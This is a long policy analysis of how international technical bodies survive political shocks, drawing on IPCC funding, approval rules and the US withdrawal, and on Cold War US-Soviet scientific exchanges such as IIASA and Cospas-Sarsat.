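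A reserve that covers a whole presidency is expensive. To replace a 30 per cent payer for four years, the network would need 4 × 0.3 × $10 million = $12 million, more than it spends in a year. Two years of cover would cost $6 million, or $3 million if the payer's share were 15 per cent. Given how long WHO needed to shrink, two years seems a reasonable target. A large reserve can also discourage contributions, because finance ministries dislike giving money to an organisation that appears to have plenty. The climate panel began 2025 with enough to cover two and a half years of spending, which may have made its appeals for money seem less urgent.

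Donors give up some freedom when they make multi-year pledges, and governments whose legislatures approve money one year at a time may be unable to make them. The organisation receiving the pledges also has to read its accounts carefully. The climate panel records a pledge as income in the year it learns of it, so its accounts show CHF 13.8 million of income for 2018, although much of that money arrived later. Pledges are most useful if they end in different years. Otherwise an organisation may have to renew most of its funding at once, possibly just after an election in its largest donor country.

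Support in kind can be expensive to replace, even though it costs the organisation little while it lasts. Each agreement should name another laboratory that could take over, and the budget should show the cost of switching to it. Splitting the work between two countries, as the climate panel does with its support units, slows coordination but prevents one government from ending all of it.

### Whether a smaller share weakens a powerful state's commitment

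A government that pays less may care less about the organisation. Its officials have a smaller programme to defend at home, and if money buys influence, the government will also have less influence. Debre and Dijkstra allow that organisations may be strong because major powers invest in them. If so, a cap could weaken the commitment that had kept an organisation alive.

The American record gives only limited support to this worry. The United States was WHO's largest donor and left anyway, and the withdrawal order described American payments as unfairly large. At NATO, President Trump welcomed a new budget formula that reduced the American share to match Germany's. The high share was a grievance in both cases, but both come from one country under one president, and another government might value an organisation more because it paid for much of it.

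A member that pays a large share of the budget can also threaten to leave more effectively. The other members may have to accept almost any demand if the reserve would run out within months. A reserve that would last two years gives them time to negotiate or find other donors, and if the government making the threat is near the end of its term, it may leave office before the reserve runs out.

A powerful state can have a strong interest in an organisation without paying for most of it. The state might host a laboratory, supply reference samples or rely on the results for its own regulations. American scientists kept taking part in WHO's influenza work after their government stopped paying, because the United States still needed other countries' samples. A designer who lowers a large member's share of the costs should therefore try to increase what that member gets from the work.

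## Deciding how far governments control the findings: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Governments that pay for a technical body usually want a say in what it publishes. If they approve the findings sentence by sentence, they will struggle to disown the report later, but they can also delay it or soften its conclusions. Experts who publish on their own authority can work faster and write more bluntly, but no government is accountable for what they conclude.

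After the Trump administration cancelled the National Climate Assessment, two scientific societies teamed up to publish papers that would update it, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. The societies didn't need government approval, but agencies don't have to use the papers. The IPCC combines independent work with government control, because scientists write its reports and governments approve the summaries.

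### How the panel works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the panel in 1988, without a treaty of its own. Carbon Brief reported that Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a former vice-chair, said on Twitter that an agreement between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had made this easier. The panel completed six full assessments between 1990 and 2023.

Each assessment has three main reports, written by separate working groups. The first group covers the physical science, the second covers the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and the third covers ways to cut emissions. Governments elect two co-chairs for each group, along with the panel's chair and vice-chairs, for the whole assessment cycle. The two parent bodies provide the two senior posts in the secretariat. Technical support units do much of the daily work, helping each group's co-chairs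 and authors. In a budget paper, the IPCC (2025) thanks 12 governments for supporting these units.

The first assessment had around 100 authors. For the seventh, now under way, the elected scientists chose 664 experts from 3,771 nominees, or about 18 per cent, according to the IPCC (2025). Richard Alley, an ice researcher and former author, told Inside Climate News that serving as an author is mostly unpaid and can take hundreds of hours.

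Drafts go through three reviews, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) explains. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. Delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The authors are there to make sure that each change still fits the chapters behind it. Governments accept the chapters as a whole without negotiating their sentences, so their control varies a good deal from one document to another:

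| Document or decision | Who prepares it | What governments do | What one objecting government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chapters | Authors | Comment on drafts, then accept the whole report | Press for changes during review |
| Summary for policymakers | Authors | Approve every line by consensus | Hold up a sentence until the wording changes |
| Timetable and budget | Scientific leaders and secretariat | Decide by consensus | Hold up the decision |
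| Progress reports | Co-chairs | Take note of them | Prevent the panel from taking note |

### One finding from draft to approved sentence

The panel's best-known early finding came from its second assessment, in 1995. Benjamin Santer, an American climate scientist, led the chapter on whether people were already changing the climate. He and his colleagues compared observed patterns of temperature change with those that models predicted from human and natural causes. The draft summary that governments received in Madrid that November called the human influence on climate "appreciable".

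Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected that the claim was too strong. Delegates and scientists tried one adjective after another until Bert Bolin, the panel's chair, suggested "discernible", which everyone accepted. The approved summary says that the balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate".

"Discernible" was weaker than "appreciable" because it meant only that the influence could be detected, not that it was large enough to matter. But it was arguably also more accurate, because the studies behind the chapter were mainly designed to detect a human influence and could not yet measure its size with much confidence. Governments that had resisted the finding had now accepted it in public, which an independent group of scientists could not have made them do.

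The approval process also led to a dispute after the meeting. Santer revised his chapter to reflect review comments and the discussion in Madrid. In a 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article, the American physicist Frederick Seitz accused the panel of corrupting peer review. The panel's scientists replied that its procedures required such revisions. A body that edits its technical text after governments have met should publish every change and the reason for it, because critics will otherwise offer their own explanations.

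### Whether approval weakens findings

Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved texts in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016). In recent assessments, the summaries grew by between 17 and 53 per cent during government review and approval. In one summary followed through every stage, authors made most of the changes before the final meeting, and these mainly improved clarity and rigour. Changes made at the meeting added examples and nuances of expert judgement.

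This is evidence against the idea that governments mostly remove findings. But a longer text can still be weaker if the additions are qualifications. Some of the researchers had also helped run the panel's second working group, so they were not outsiders. The researchers also found exceptions, with summaries shrinking where the subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree.

The 2014 report on cutting emissions is the clearest exception. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead its chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that governments had removed almost 75 per cent of the text on this subject from part of the summary. Sometimes one or two countries were enough to remove a sentence. The full chapter kept its findings, but far fewer officials read the chapters than the summary.

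The consensus rule makes such losses likely even when each government rarely objects. If each of the 106 governments at the panel's March 2026 meeting had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance that none would object would be 0.99 to the power of 106, or about 34 per cent. This overstates the problem, because governments object in groups and most objections end in new wording. But it does show why a sentence that names countries or judges their policies is at much more risk than one about rainfall.

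At the same meeting, Saudi Arabia tried to remove material that governments had no power to approve. The first working group had annexed to its progress report the proceedings of a workshop on tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, asked for the annex to be deleted and argued that it would need line-by-line approval. The panel's legal officer answered that progress reports are not official panel products. The annex stayed, and the meeting moved on without formally noting the report.

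Approval therefore seems to do little harm to most physical findings but considerable harm to some policy findings. Delay now does more damage, because governments must also agree on when the authors may finish.

### What the American government took away

The third working group was affected first. Its support unit had ten staff, nine of them American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* recounts that NASA ended the unit's contract, citing guidance to cut non-essential consulting, and that the staff could do no panel work from 14 February 2025. Six days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the US government had barred its delegation from travelling to the panel's meeting in Hangzhou.

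Scientific American's *Trump Orders U.S. Scientists to Skip Key Climate Meeting* quotes a long-time contributor who called the support units the "core machinery" of a working group. The Biden administration had committed roughly $1.5 million a year to this unit, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. An observer at Hangzhou told the newsletter that losing the unit left a bigger gap than the co-chair's absence. The panel later put money into the unit's Malaysian half, but the authors had lost most of their experienced organisers just as the work was starting.

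The co-chair, Kate Calvin, missed the Hangzhou meeting and lost her job at NASA, but governments had elected her for the whole cycle, and she kept her place on the panel. "Kate is there and we see no route to her leaving that role," the panel's chair, Jim Skea, said in August 2025. She no longer had her government's staff to support her, but in March 2026 she was still answering governments' questions about the work of her group of 222 scientists.

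### How American scientists stayed in

A national office normally chooses which of a country's scientists to nominate to the panel. In early 2025 the US State Department cancelled this process. But the panel also accepts nominations from observer organisations, and ten American universities and research institutions were already observers. Together with the American Geophysical Union (AGU), a scientific society, they formed an alliance and opened a web portal for applicants. In April 2025 they submitted 284 nominations, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*.

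The usual national process could hardly have been faster than this route through the universities. The route worked because the universities had become observers before they needed to be, and because the panel's rules let observers make nominations as well as governments. It is still open to political pressure, since governments decide which observers to admit. In March 2026 they approved 20 new ones, including the California Institute of Technology, but left pending four older applications that Saudi Arabia wanted to dismiss.

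Sources disagree about how far American authorship fell. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted authors by the country where they work and found 55 in the United States, about a quarter fewer than the 74 in the previous cycle. The total number of authors also fell, from 721 to 664, but the United States would still have had about 68 if it had kept its previous share. Britain now has the most authors, with 59. Inside Climate News counted 46 American researchers and quoted Pamela McElwee, who helped to coordinate the nominations, as saying that American numbers had held steady since the previous cycle. Tandon's comparison is probably the better guide because it gives a figure for both cycles.

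The universities could not replace government scientists. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs much of America's climate monitoring, had eight authors in the previous cycle. In the new one it has one, who is listed as having retired in April 2025. The wider fall in American authors is not all due to the administration, since their numbers had been dropping for a decade and the panel wants more authors from developing countries. McElwee said she was not worried about having fewer Americans but was concerned that the government might tell those selected what they could do.

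The formal exit in January 2026 changed much less than the events of the previous year. The alliance said that more than 70 American citizens and US-based experts would keep their roles as authors, editors and committee members. Americans also still held senior posts. Ko Barrett, an American official at the World Meteorological Organization, was the panel's interim secretary at its October meeting (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The clearest loss was to the US government, which will have no say in the wording of the new summaries while it stays away.

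The exit did not by itself cut off data either, since the authors work from published research. Domestic decisions are the greater risk. Robbie Andrew, a researcher in Norway, told Carbon Brief that even without official American emissions reports, outsiders could get "pretty close" to the carbon dioxide figures. That works only while the government publishes detailed energy statistics. Emissions from farming and land use are much harder to estimate from outside.

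### A timetable dispute that began before 2025

The panel's most serious problem in late 2026, a dispute over when to publish its main reports, began a year before President Trump returned to office. The seventh assessment started in July 2023. In January 2024, governments agreed to publish its final synthesis in 2029 but could not agree on dates for the three main reports. They failed again at each of the next five meetings, the last in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

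Governments disagree about whether all three reports should be ready for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a UN climate summit in late 2028. Many developed countries and small island states want all three by then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya are among those that want at least one to come later. They argue that a compressed schedule would leave developing countries too little time to review drafts, and that the panel should not arrange its science around one political process. An envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty", and some opponents suspect that the countries seeking it simply want to keep inconvenient findings out of the stocktake.

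By the end of the Addis Ababa meeting, governments had narrowed seven proposals to four. All four schedule the physical science report for April or May 2028 and differ mainly on the timing of the other two reports. The last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest schedule and in July 2029 under the slowest. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so its experts would have only the first report in time under any of the four. The choice between them, which governments have debated for nearly three years, matters mostly for the summit at the end of 2028.

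The same quarrel helped cause the panel's budget emergency. In November, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) reported that panel authors had written an open letter about funding and dates. The December budget deal postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that the reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026, so by his reckoning it is now too late to meet that date.

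Skea called the deal an encouraging sign of resilience. Robert Vautard, co-chair of the first working group, said the panel's press release was "misleading" because work would continue only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

Drafting has continued throughout. PINA reported that all three groups had made progress on their first drafts by mid-2026, although the third had to meet online because of travel restrictions in the Middle East. In 2027, governments are due to consider a special report on cities at a meeting in Singapore, and two reports on methods for counting emissions should appear.

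The absence of the United States from the 2025 meetings may have made agreement harder. Sue Biniaz, a former American negotiator, told Carbon Brief that her country had often acted as a broker in the wider UN climate talks. But the deadlock was already a year old when the Americans stopped coming, so their return would probably not end it.

### Two explanations of why the panel persists

Government approval of the panel's summaries did not keep the United States from leaving. The country had attended every plenary until 2025 and helped to approve six assessments, but approval by earlier presidents did not bind a new one who rejected the subject. The usual explanation for the panel's long life, that governments have little reason to attack a body whose summaries they have approved, is therefore incomplete.

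Ownership of the findings better explains why other reluctant governments remain. Although Saudi Arabia has objected to annexes, workshops and schedules, it keeps sending delegates because it can hold up a sentence only if it is in the room. This power keeps major oil producers in the process and makes the approved findings harder for them to dismiss, but it also lets them slow the panel's work.

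The American evidence is stronger for the other explanation, that the scientists can carry on without any one government. Within about two months of the first restrictions, universities had replaced the national nomination process, and Calvin kept her post. Private donors paid for travel, and none of these arrangements depended on the US government's consent.

But the scientists had no substitute for NOAA's experts, and volunteers could hardly match the paid team that the third working group lost. Scientists also cannot adopt a budget, set publication dates or approve a summary. If the Singapore meeting fails, authors in every country may have finished drafts but no agreed date for publishing them.

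So the two explanations apply to different parts of the panel. The scientific community kept the drafting going when one government left, while shared ownership kept most of the other governments involved. The American case can't show whether the authors could keep working if several large governments withdrew at once, because the remaining members still supplied nominations, support units and money.

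### How much control to give governments

A new body can copy the panel's division between chapters and summary without copying its other rules. Governments would approve a short summary, and the authors would decide what goes into the technical report. Both should appear on the same day, so that anyone can see what the summary leaves out. Where members cannot agree on a sentence, the summary could print the authors' wording and name the governments that object. A single country could then record its dissent but not veto the sentence. Some governments would refuse to join on those terms, and a body that needs them may have to accept the veto.

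The timetable needs different treatment, because the panel sets it by consensus and any government that wants a delay can get one by withholding agreement. It would be safer to write the length of a cycle into the founding rules and require a consensus to change it. This may be less contentious than it sounds, because India and Saudi Arabia both asked for fixed-length cycles in March 2026, and India proposed seven years. However, Saudi Arabia also wanted every procedural decision to require a consensus, which would create more opportunities for delay.

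A seven-year cycle is too slow for subjects in which the evidence changes every few months. For those subjects, independent experts could publish technical results as they produce them, and governments could approve a summary every year or two. A government could still ignore the interim results, but it could not stop other members from reading them.

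## Choosing channels between rival states: Cold War scientific exchanges

The fear that the other side will learn more gives rival governments an extra reason to limit joint technical work. The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together through most of the Cold War, using several kinds of channel at once. The same political shocks hit all of these channels, which makes it easier to see which designs survived.

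### Four channels

| Channel | Legal form | Who paid | How the sides kept count | Main gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government exchanges | Fixed-term agreements between governments, from 1958 | Each government's own agencies | Delegations, visitors and hours worked | Americans reached Soviet sites, ships and patients; Soviet visitors learned American methods |
| Academy exchanges | Short agreements between the two academies of sciences, from 1959 | On the American side, mainly a federal science agency | Months of visits in each direction | Personal contacts and knowledge of each other's research |
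| Systems-analysis institute | Charter among non-governmental members, 1972 | One-third each from the two powers, the rest from other members | Senior posts and vetoes | Joint research; a view of the other bloc |
| Satellite rescue service | Memorandum between agencies, 1979; agreement between states, 1988 | Each country paid for its own equipment | Pieces of equipment supplied | Rescues, mostly of Westerners; a system that Soviet ships could use |

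In the 1958 agreement, the Soviet government mainly wanted technology visits, while the US government wanted American culture and information to reach Soviet citizens. Glenn Schweitzer's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (National Research Council, 2004) reports that American officials often withheld approval for technology visits until the Soviet side accepted more cultural ones. The governments renegotiated their quotas about every two years, so either could disrupt the programme by delaying. Byrnes's *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* recounts that Soviet proposals due in August 1967 arrived in April 1968, more than three months after the new period had begun. The proposals cut technical delegations from 14 to 11.

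Eleven specialised agreements on science and technology took effect between 1972 and 1974, in fields from space to artificial hearts. Declassified papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* show how hard it was to tell who gained. In 1982 two American experts spent four weeks in the Soviet Union collecting more than 500 varieties of wild grasses and legumes. The trip cost the United States about $9,300, and the Soviet hosts provided transport and an interpreter. The US Department of Agriculture reported that only the United States had benefited, but added that a Soviet team had collected over 1,000 varieties of wild sunflower in America four years earlier. An exchange that balances over several years can look one-sided in a single year. Congress nevertheless required agencies to report, for each year, the hours worked, the money spent and whether the two sides had received information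 of equal value.

Some projects avoided this problem because neither country could have done them alone. One study followed 1,648 heart patients, about a third of them Soviet, to compare coronary surgery in the United States with intensive drug treatment in the Soviet Union. The agreements also gave Soviet scientists political cover. According to a Congressional Research Service (1977) document on the oceans agreement, researchers would have found ways to cooperate without it, but it made the projects they wanted official, which mattered most on the Soviet side.

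The academies' agreement emphasised visits by individual scientists. At its peak in the mid-1970s, it paid for 167 person-months of visits a year in each direction. Many American scientists had hoped it would be free of government interference, but the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency, provided the money, the Soviet academy's institutes belonged to the state, and both governments could refuse visas. A review panel surveyed more than 100 American participants in 1977. It concluded that they had probably taught their Soviet colleagues more than they had learned, but the programme was still worthwhile because it kept them informed about Soviet science.

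The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, uses mathematical models to study large problems such as energy supply and pollution. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) explains that IIASA's members were scientific organisations because neither the United States nor West Germany would sign an intergovernmental agreement that included East Germany. The negotiators planned a $3 million budget, with $1 million each from the American and Soviet members and $100,000 from each of the other ten. An American ran the institute, a Soviet official chaired its council, and the voting rules gave each bloc an effective veto.

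The plan for the institute had already survived one change of president. Lyndon Johnson proposed it in 1966 to build bridges to the Soviet bloc, but his envoy, McGeorge Bundy, left this aim out of the written report he circulated and described only the value of the research. After Richard Nixon took office, Bundy discussed the idea with Nixon's advisers and suggested that the US National Academy of Sciences manage American participation with NSF money. Nixon put the NSF in charge in October 1969. He might have found it harder to adopt the plan if it had been widely known as Johnson's diplomatic project.

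The fourth channel, Cospas-Sarsat, finds aircraft and ships in distress. An emergency beacon sends a radio signal to a passing satellite, which relays it to a ground station. The station works out the beacon's position from the change in the signal's frequency as the satellite moves, and alerts the nearest rescue service. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for Congress, describes two separate systems, one Soviet and the other American, Canadian and French. The systems used compatible signals, but the two sides exchanged no technology. National administrations kept responsibility for the system, according to *A little history* by CNES, the French space agency.

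### Agreements that stayed in force while the work shrank

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the American government sharply cut funding for joint science and suspended all work under the agriculture agreement. Two years later Poland's government imposed martial law. The Reagan administration held Moscow responsible and in 1982 let the agreements on space, energy and general science and technology expire. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the administration stopped negotiating a renewal of the transport agreement. Seven of the eleven agreements remained, but activity was less than 20 per cent of its 1979 level.

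Officials compared the number of Americans taking part in 1982 with the number in 1979:

| Agreement | Legal status at the end of 1982 | American participation as a share of 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | In force | 75% |
| Health and artificial hearts | In force | 54% |
| Transport | In force | 50% |
| Environment | In force | 45% |
| Agriculture | In force | 21% |
| Science and technology | Expired in July | 11% |
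| World oceans | In force | 5% |
| Energy | Expired in June | 0% |

Although the two governments renewed the oceans agreement in 1981, participation fell further under it than under the general science agreement, which expired. Participant numbers can understate the value of the remaining cooperation. In 1982, the few participants included 13 American scientists whose work on a Soviet research ship saved the US ocean agency NOAA about $1.25 million. By 1983, however, the agreement produced only a few routine visits.

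The administration had kept the remaining agreements so that work could expand again if relations improved. But it also banned high-level contacts, so nobody could appoint an American co-chair for the environmental agreement, and the Environmental Protection Agency struggled to arrange even minor business. In health research, existing projects were due to finish within three years and nobody had authority to start new ones. American officials wrote that they had "retained the cooperative structure while watching them atrophy". Designers can detect this kind of decline earlier by counting new projects as well as current ones, since a programme can look busy for years while it completes old work.

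Some work also outlasted its agreement, and people who already had a partner, equipment and a task could often find another legal basis for continuing. American instruments flew on a Soviet satellite carrying biological experiments in December 1983, more than a year after the space agreement had expired. The US National Bureau of Standards planned to renew its memorandum with the Soviet academy, although the science agreement under which the memorandum began had expired. Officials also proposed moving a project on a special type of concrete from the science agreement to the housing agreement, which was still in force.

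### What the academies stopped and what they continued

The US National Academy of Sciences imposed its own sanctions after the Soviet government exiled the physicist Andrei Sakharov, a critic of its policies, to the city of Gorky. In February 1980 the academy suspended joint workshops and new projects for six months, then extended the suspension until 1985. It let individual scientists decide whether to visit, and those visits continued.

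The academy exempted talks on nuclear arms control, which it considered too important to stop. Specialists from the two academies met in June 1981 to plan the talks and held the first full meeting in January 1982, just after martial law began in Poland. They had met 30 times by 2004.

Visits by individuals continued despite political tensions, but NSF budget cuts reduced them to 50 person-months a year in each direction by the early 1980s, 70 per cent below the peak. The suspension of workshops also weakened the academy's influence. By the mid-1980s its leaders realised they had lost so much contact with the Soviet academy that they could no longer hope to help persecuted scientists through it. In 1985 they decided to resume broad cooperation, although Sakharov was still in exile.

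Relations between the governments were improving too. In June 1985 officials revived the 1973 agriculture agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Revive Farm Accord Frozen Over Afghanistan*. Richmond, in his account of the science exchanges, points out that their structure was still in place when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met that November and signalled new interest. This is some evidence for keeping a dormant agreement in place. But the academies, which had stopped their workshops altogether, also restarted quickly, signing a new agreement in 1986 and getting many activities under way within months.

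Funding made the exchanges easier. The NSF was offering about $400,000 a year, and in 1984 the MacArthur Foundation had given the American academy $3 million for ten years of work with Soviet and Chinese scientists. According to the National Research Council, the foundation paid in full at the start, and investment earnings later raised the sum to more than $5 million. No later government could cancel the grant, and the academy could plan further ahead than the federal budget allowed.

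The two academies held ten scientific workshops between 1987 and 1989, and the American side rated nearly all of them useful. Early in 1988 they replaced their two-year pact with a five-year one, under which each academy would send at least six scholars for two to four weeks, according to The Scientist's *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets*. The longer term gave the exchanges a better chance of lasting beyond the American election ten months later.

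### How the systems-analysis institute replaced its American sponsor

The Reagan administration's first budget proposal halved funding for the NSF's international programmes, and the NSF chose to stop funding IIASA, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration removed it again from the next budget, adding national security to its reasons. Congress rejected the other arguments but left the judgement on security to the president. In March 1982 the White House confirmed that it had withdrawn all support, citing Soviet misuse of the institute and events in Poland. The National Academy of Sciences gave notice that it would leave IIASA at the end of the year.

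The American membership in the institute did not belong to the government, so another organisation could take it over. A group of former directors and other supporters had begun planning in December 1981, before the academy gave notice. They first tried to reverse the decision, then looked for a new sponsor. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society in Massachusetts, took over on 1 January 1983, with no gap in membership.

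For 1983 it raised $1.15 million, or 57 per cent of the American dues, which left the institute about $870,000 short. The other members tolerated the shortfall, and in 1987 they revised the scale of contributions to match what the Americans could pay, which by then was about half their dues. Most of the East European members had also cut their hard-currency payments in proportion.

The institute came closer to collapse than its continuous membership suggests. In 1982 Soviet leaders decided to leave because it was hard to justify paying for an institute that the American government would not support. Alexei Kosygin, the premier who had backed the project, had died two years earlier. His son-in-law Jermen Gvishiani, the chief Soviet negotiator for the institute, had connections that few institutions could count on in a defender. He organised party officials to lobby for it, and they eventually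 won over Yuri Andropov, who was about to become the country's leader.

Non-governmental membership also gave Britain the legal option of changing sponsors. When the Royal Society left after the American government withdrew, the Fellowship of Engineering was willing to take its place but could not find the money. In both countries, replacing a sponsor depended on the new one having donors.

The American government resumed its support slowly. In 1984 it agreed to consider paying for individual projects if they passed a security review. The American Academy applied for $500,000 for six projects in October 1985, and the National Security Council rejected the application 17 months later. In 1989 the academy warned that it would leave unless the government restored full support. By then the Cold War was ending, and President George H. W. Bush wanted an international centre for research on climate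 change. The institute's members agreed on a new programme on global environmental and economic change, which suited the White House and also appealed to other countries. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* dates the return of full federal funding to 1992. The National Academies resumed the membership in 2003.

The founders had given little thought to the organisations that would represent the institute in each country. McDonald recommends stronger national support and more money from industry and philanthropists. A designer could also ask each member to name a backup organisation, and test once a year whether the backup could still raise the dues.

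### A rescue service that depended on Soviet satellites

Cospas-Sarsat went through the worst years with much less disruption. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in June 1982, just as the Reagan administration was letting the space and science agreements lapse. An American satellite followed in March 1983 but failed in June 1984, and its replacement reached orbit that December. For about half of those two and a half years, the service depended entirely on Soviet satellites. Participants told the Office of Technology Assessment that cooperation didn't suffer, and in October 1984 the agencies signed a new memorandum committing them to run the service until 1990.

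By that month the system had helped to rescue 312 people, about half of them in American cases and none from the Soviet bloc. Soviet aircraft and ships did not routinely carry the beacons, whereas more than 200,000 American civilian aircraft and 6,000 ships had them. The Soviet Union mainly wanted a compatible system for its merchant fleet, so its benefits were still to come. It probably also gained prestige from rescuing Westerners, though this is hard to measure.

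The four countries turned the arrangement into an intergovernmental agreement in 1988. The Cospas-Sarsat agreement lists what each country supplies. The Soviet Union and the United States each provided two satellite platforms. France and Canada supplied equipment for the American platforms, and the Soviet Union equipped its own. The parties share only the common administrative costs, which they split equally. Because each country pays for its own equipment, a government that falls behind does not leave the others with an unpaid bill, although they may have to fill a gap in coverage.

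A party can leave after one year's notice, but it must try to keep its existing equipment in service and consult the others about who will take over. This comes closer than most exit clauses to protecting the work as well as the membership, but it is still weak because a party only has to "endeavour" to ensure continuity, and each party's funding depends on its legislature. The agreement initially ran for 15 years and now renews automatically every five years, so no government has to sign anything for the service to continue. According to NOAA's *History of the SARSAT program*, 45 other countries and organisations have joined the original four.

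### Leaks and spying

Critics argued that the exchanges helped a hostile power. The Soviet Union was trying hard to obtain Western military technology, and in the early 1980s many US Defense Department officials wanted to isolate its scientists. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that Soviet research was too bureaucratic to progress easily on its own and that exchange programmes helped it catch up. Some critics said the agriculture agreements mainly benefited Soviet farming.

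The critics were right that the Soviet government misused some visits. A National Academy of Sciences panel reported in 1982 that Soviet participants in the academy exchange had sometimes received intelligence assignments and had gone beyond their agreed subjects. It also found that a substantial amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, much of it useful to the military, but that universities and open scientific contact accounted for an insignificant part. The Reagan administration told Congress much the same about the government agreements. Intelligence agencies reviewed proposed activities, rarely found a risk, and had activities changed or cancelled when they did.

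More than 25 American evaluations from the 1970s and early 1980s generally found that the exchanges had leaked little military technology. But some of the evaluators were also responsible for the exchanges and had reason to defend them, and successful spying may leave no trace. The evaluations attributed the low leakage mainly to the lack of cooperation in militarily important fields. The evidence therefore supports exchanges in subjects like oceanography much better than exchanges in advanced AI, where civilian and military uses are hard to separate.

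IIASA's first director, Howard Raiffa, guarded against spying by keeping confidential research out of the institute. He never locked his office, and he suspected that some of his staff worked for intelligence services but tolerated them. This policy protected the institute's information better than its reputation. In 1981 a British magazine accused a Soviet official there of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it but resigned immediately, and the report caused trouble in Washington just as the new administration was reviewing its support for the institute. In the 1990s, people who had seen the classified evidence of Soviet misuse still disagreed about it. Some thought it justified the American withdrawal, while others called it an embarrassment to American intelligence.

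The United States gathered useful information too. In 1982 it spent about $14,000 to send three agricultural officials to inspect the Soviet grain crop, which affected world prices and American exports. An American participant in the joint work on concrete used what he had learned to win a contract for building missile bases.

Exchanges were much worse at revealing what the other side was determined to hide. In April 1988 American scientists attended a workshop on vaccines in Moscow and were disappointed by the level of Soviet research. They learned a few years later that the Soviet government had kept a large network of military biology institutes out of the workshop, including some with the skills under discussion. No one could have discovered this by counting the visitors on each side. An agreement between rivals should therefore specify access to particular laboratories and data, as well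 as equal numbers of visitors.

### The nuclear laboratories after the Cold War

The most trusting relationship began after the Soviet Union broke up. In February 1992 both governments allowed the directors of their nuclear weapons laboratories to visit each other, according to CISAC's *Nuclear cooperation essential*. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited two formerly secret Russian cities. For more than two decades afterwards, scientists who had designed weapons against each other's countries worked together on nuclear safety, security and basic science. Economic chaos in Russia had put thousands of weapons at risk, along with enough material to make tens of thousands more, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*.

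*Epilogue* (Hecker, 2023) credits this work with a critical part in preventing disaster. Nobody stole, sold or diverted a Russian nuclear weapon, and little material or expertise leaked out. But Hecker was one of the main participants, and nobody can know what would have happened without the cooperation, since Russian guards and scientists had strong reasons of their own to prevent theft. Still, few of the Cold War exchanges can be said to have addressed such a serious danger.

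After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Department of Energy slowed several joint projects, and the two sides soon stopped almost all their nuclear security work. The Pulitzer Center quotes Nikolai Ponomarev-Stepnoi, a former vice-president of Russia's Kurchatov Institute, as saying that the two sides should cooperate "regardless of anything happening in Ukraine or anywhere else". In Roll Call (2015), an American official worried about whether Russia would maintain the fences and cameras that the programme had installed. Russia's state nuclear company blamed Washington for the break. In autumn 2016, Moscow suspended an agreement on disposing of weapons plutonium and ended two others, including a research agreement that was only three years old (Hecker 2016).

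The scientists trusted each other, but every visit to a closed laboratory still needed permission from both governments. Private academies could not take over the work because it involved nuclear secrets. The United States had also paid for much of the security work in Russia, so the relationship resembled aid, which may have become harder for the Russian government to accept as the country recovered.

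### Which explanations fit

Mutual practical need only partly explains which exchanges survived. The United States gave up the space agreement even though officials believed that it clearly favoured the American side. Ocean research almost stopped even though it saved NOAA money, and the laboratory work ended while both countries still needed secure nuclear material. Cospas-Sarsat differed mainly in how quickly and visibly people would have suffered if it had stopped. If a government had switched off its satellites, rescuers might have missed a sinking ship that week, whereas cancelling a research cruise harms no identifiable person.

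Low visibility helped exchanges survive when leaders wanted to make a political point. The American academy stopped its workshops, which had publicly signalled that cooperation was acceptable, but let individual visits continue. Presidents also ended agreements that earlier summits had made famous. Low visibility did not protect the individual visits from budget cuts, however. Cospas-Sarsat was popular and survived despite being well publicised, so visibility endangers a programme mainly when the public sees it as a favour to the rival.

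Non-governmental sponsors clearly mattered at IIASA, where one could replace another, but they were not always steadier than governments. The National Academy of Sciences chose to keep its workshops suspended for five years, and it left IIASA when the White House asked it to.

The evidence for having several member states is the weakest. McDonald believes that the institute would have been much less likely to survive with only two members, and the Office of Technology Assessment says that the rescue service ran smoothly partly because it was multilateral. But both organizations had other advantages, and two cases are too few to separate their effects. Other members can also leave when a large one does. After the American government withdrew from the institute, Britain left too, and French support began a long decline.

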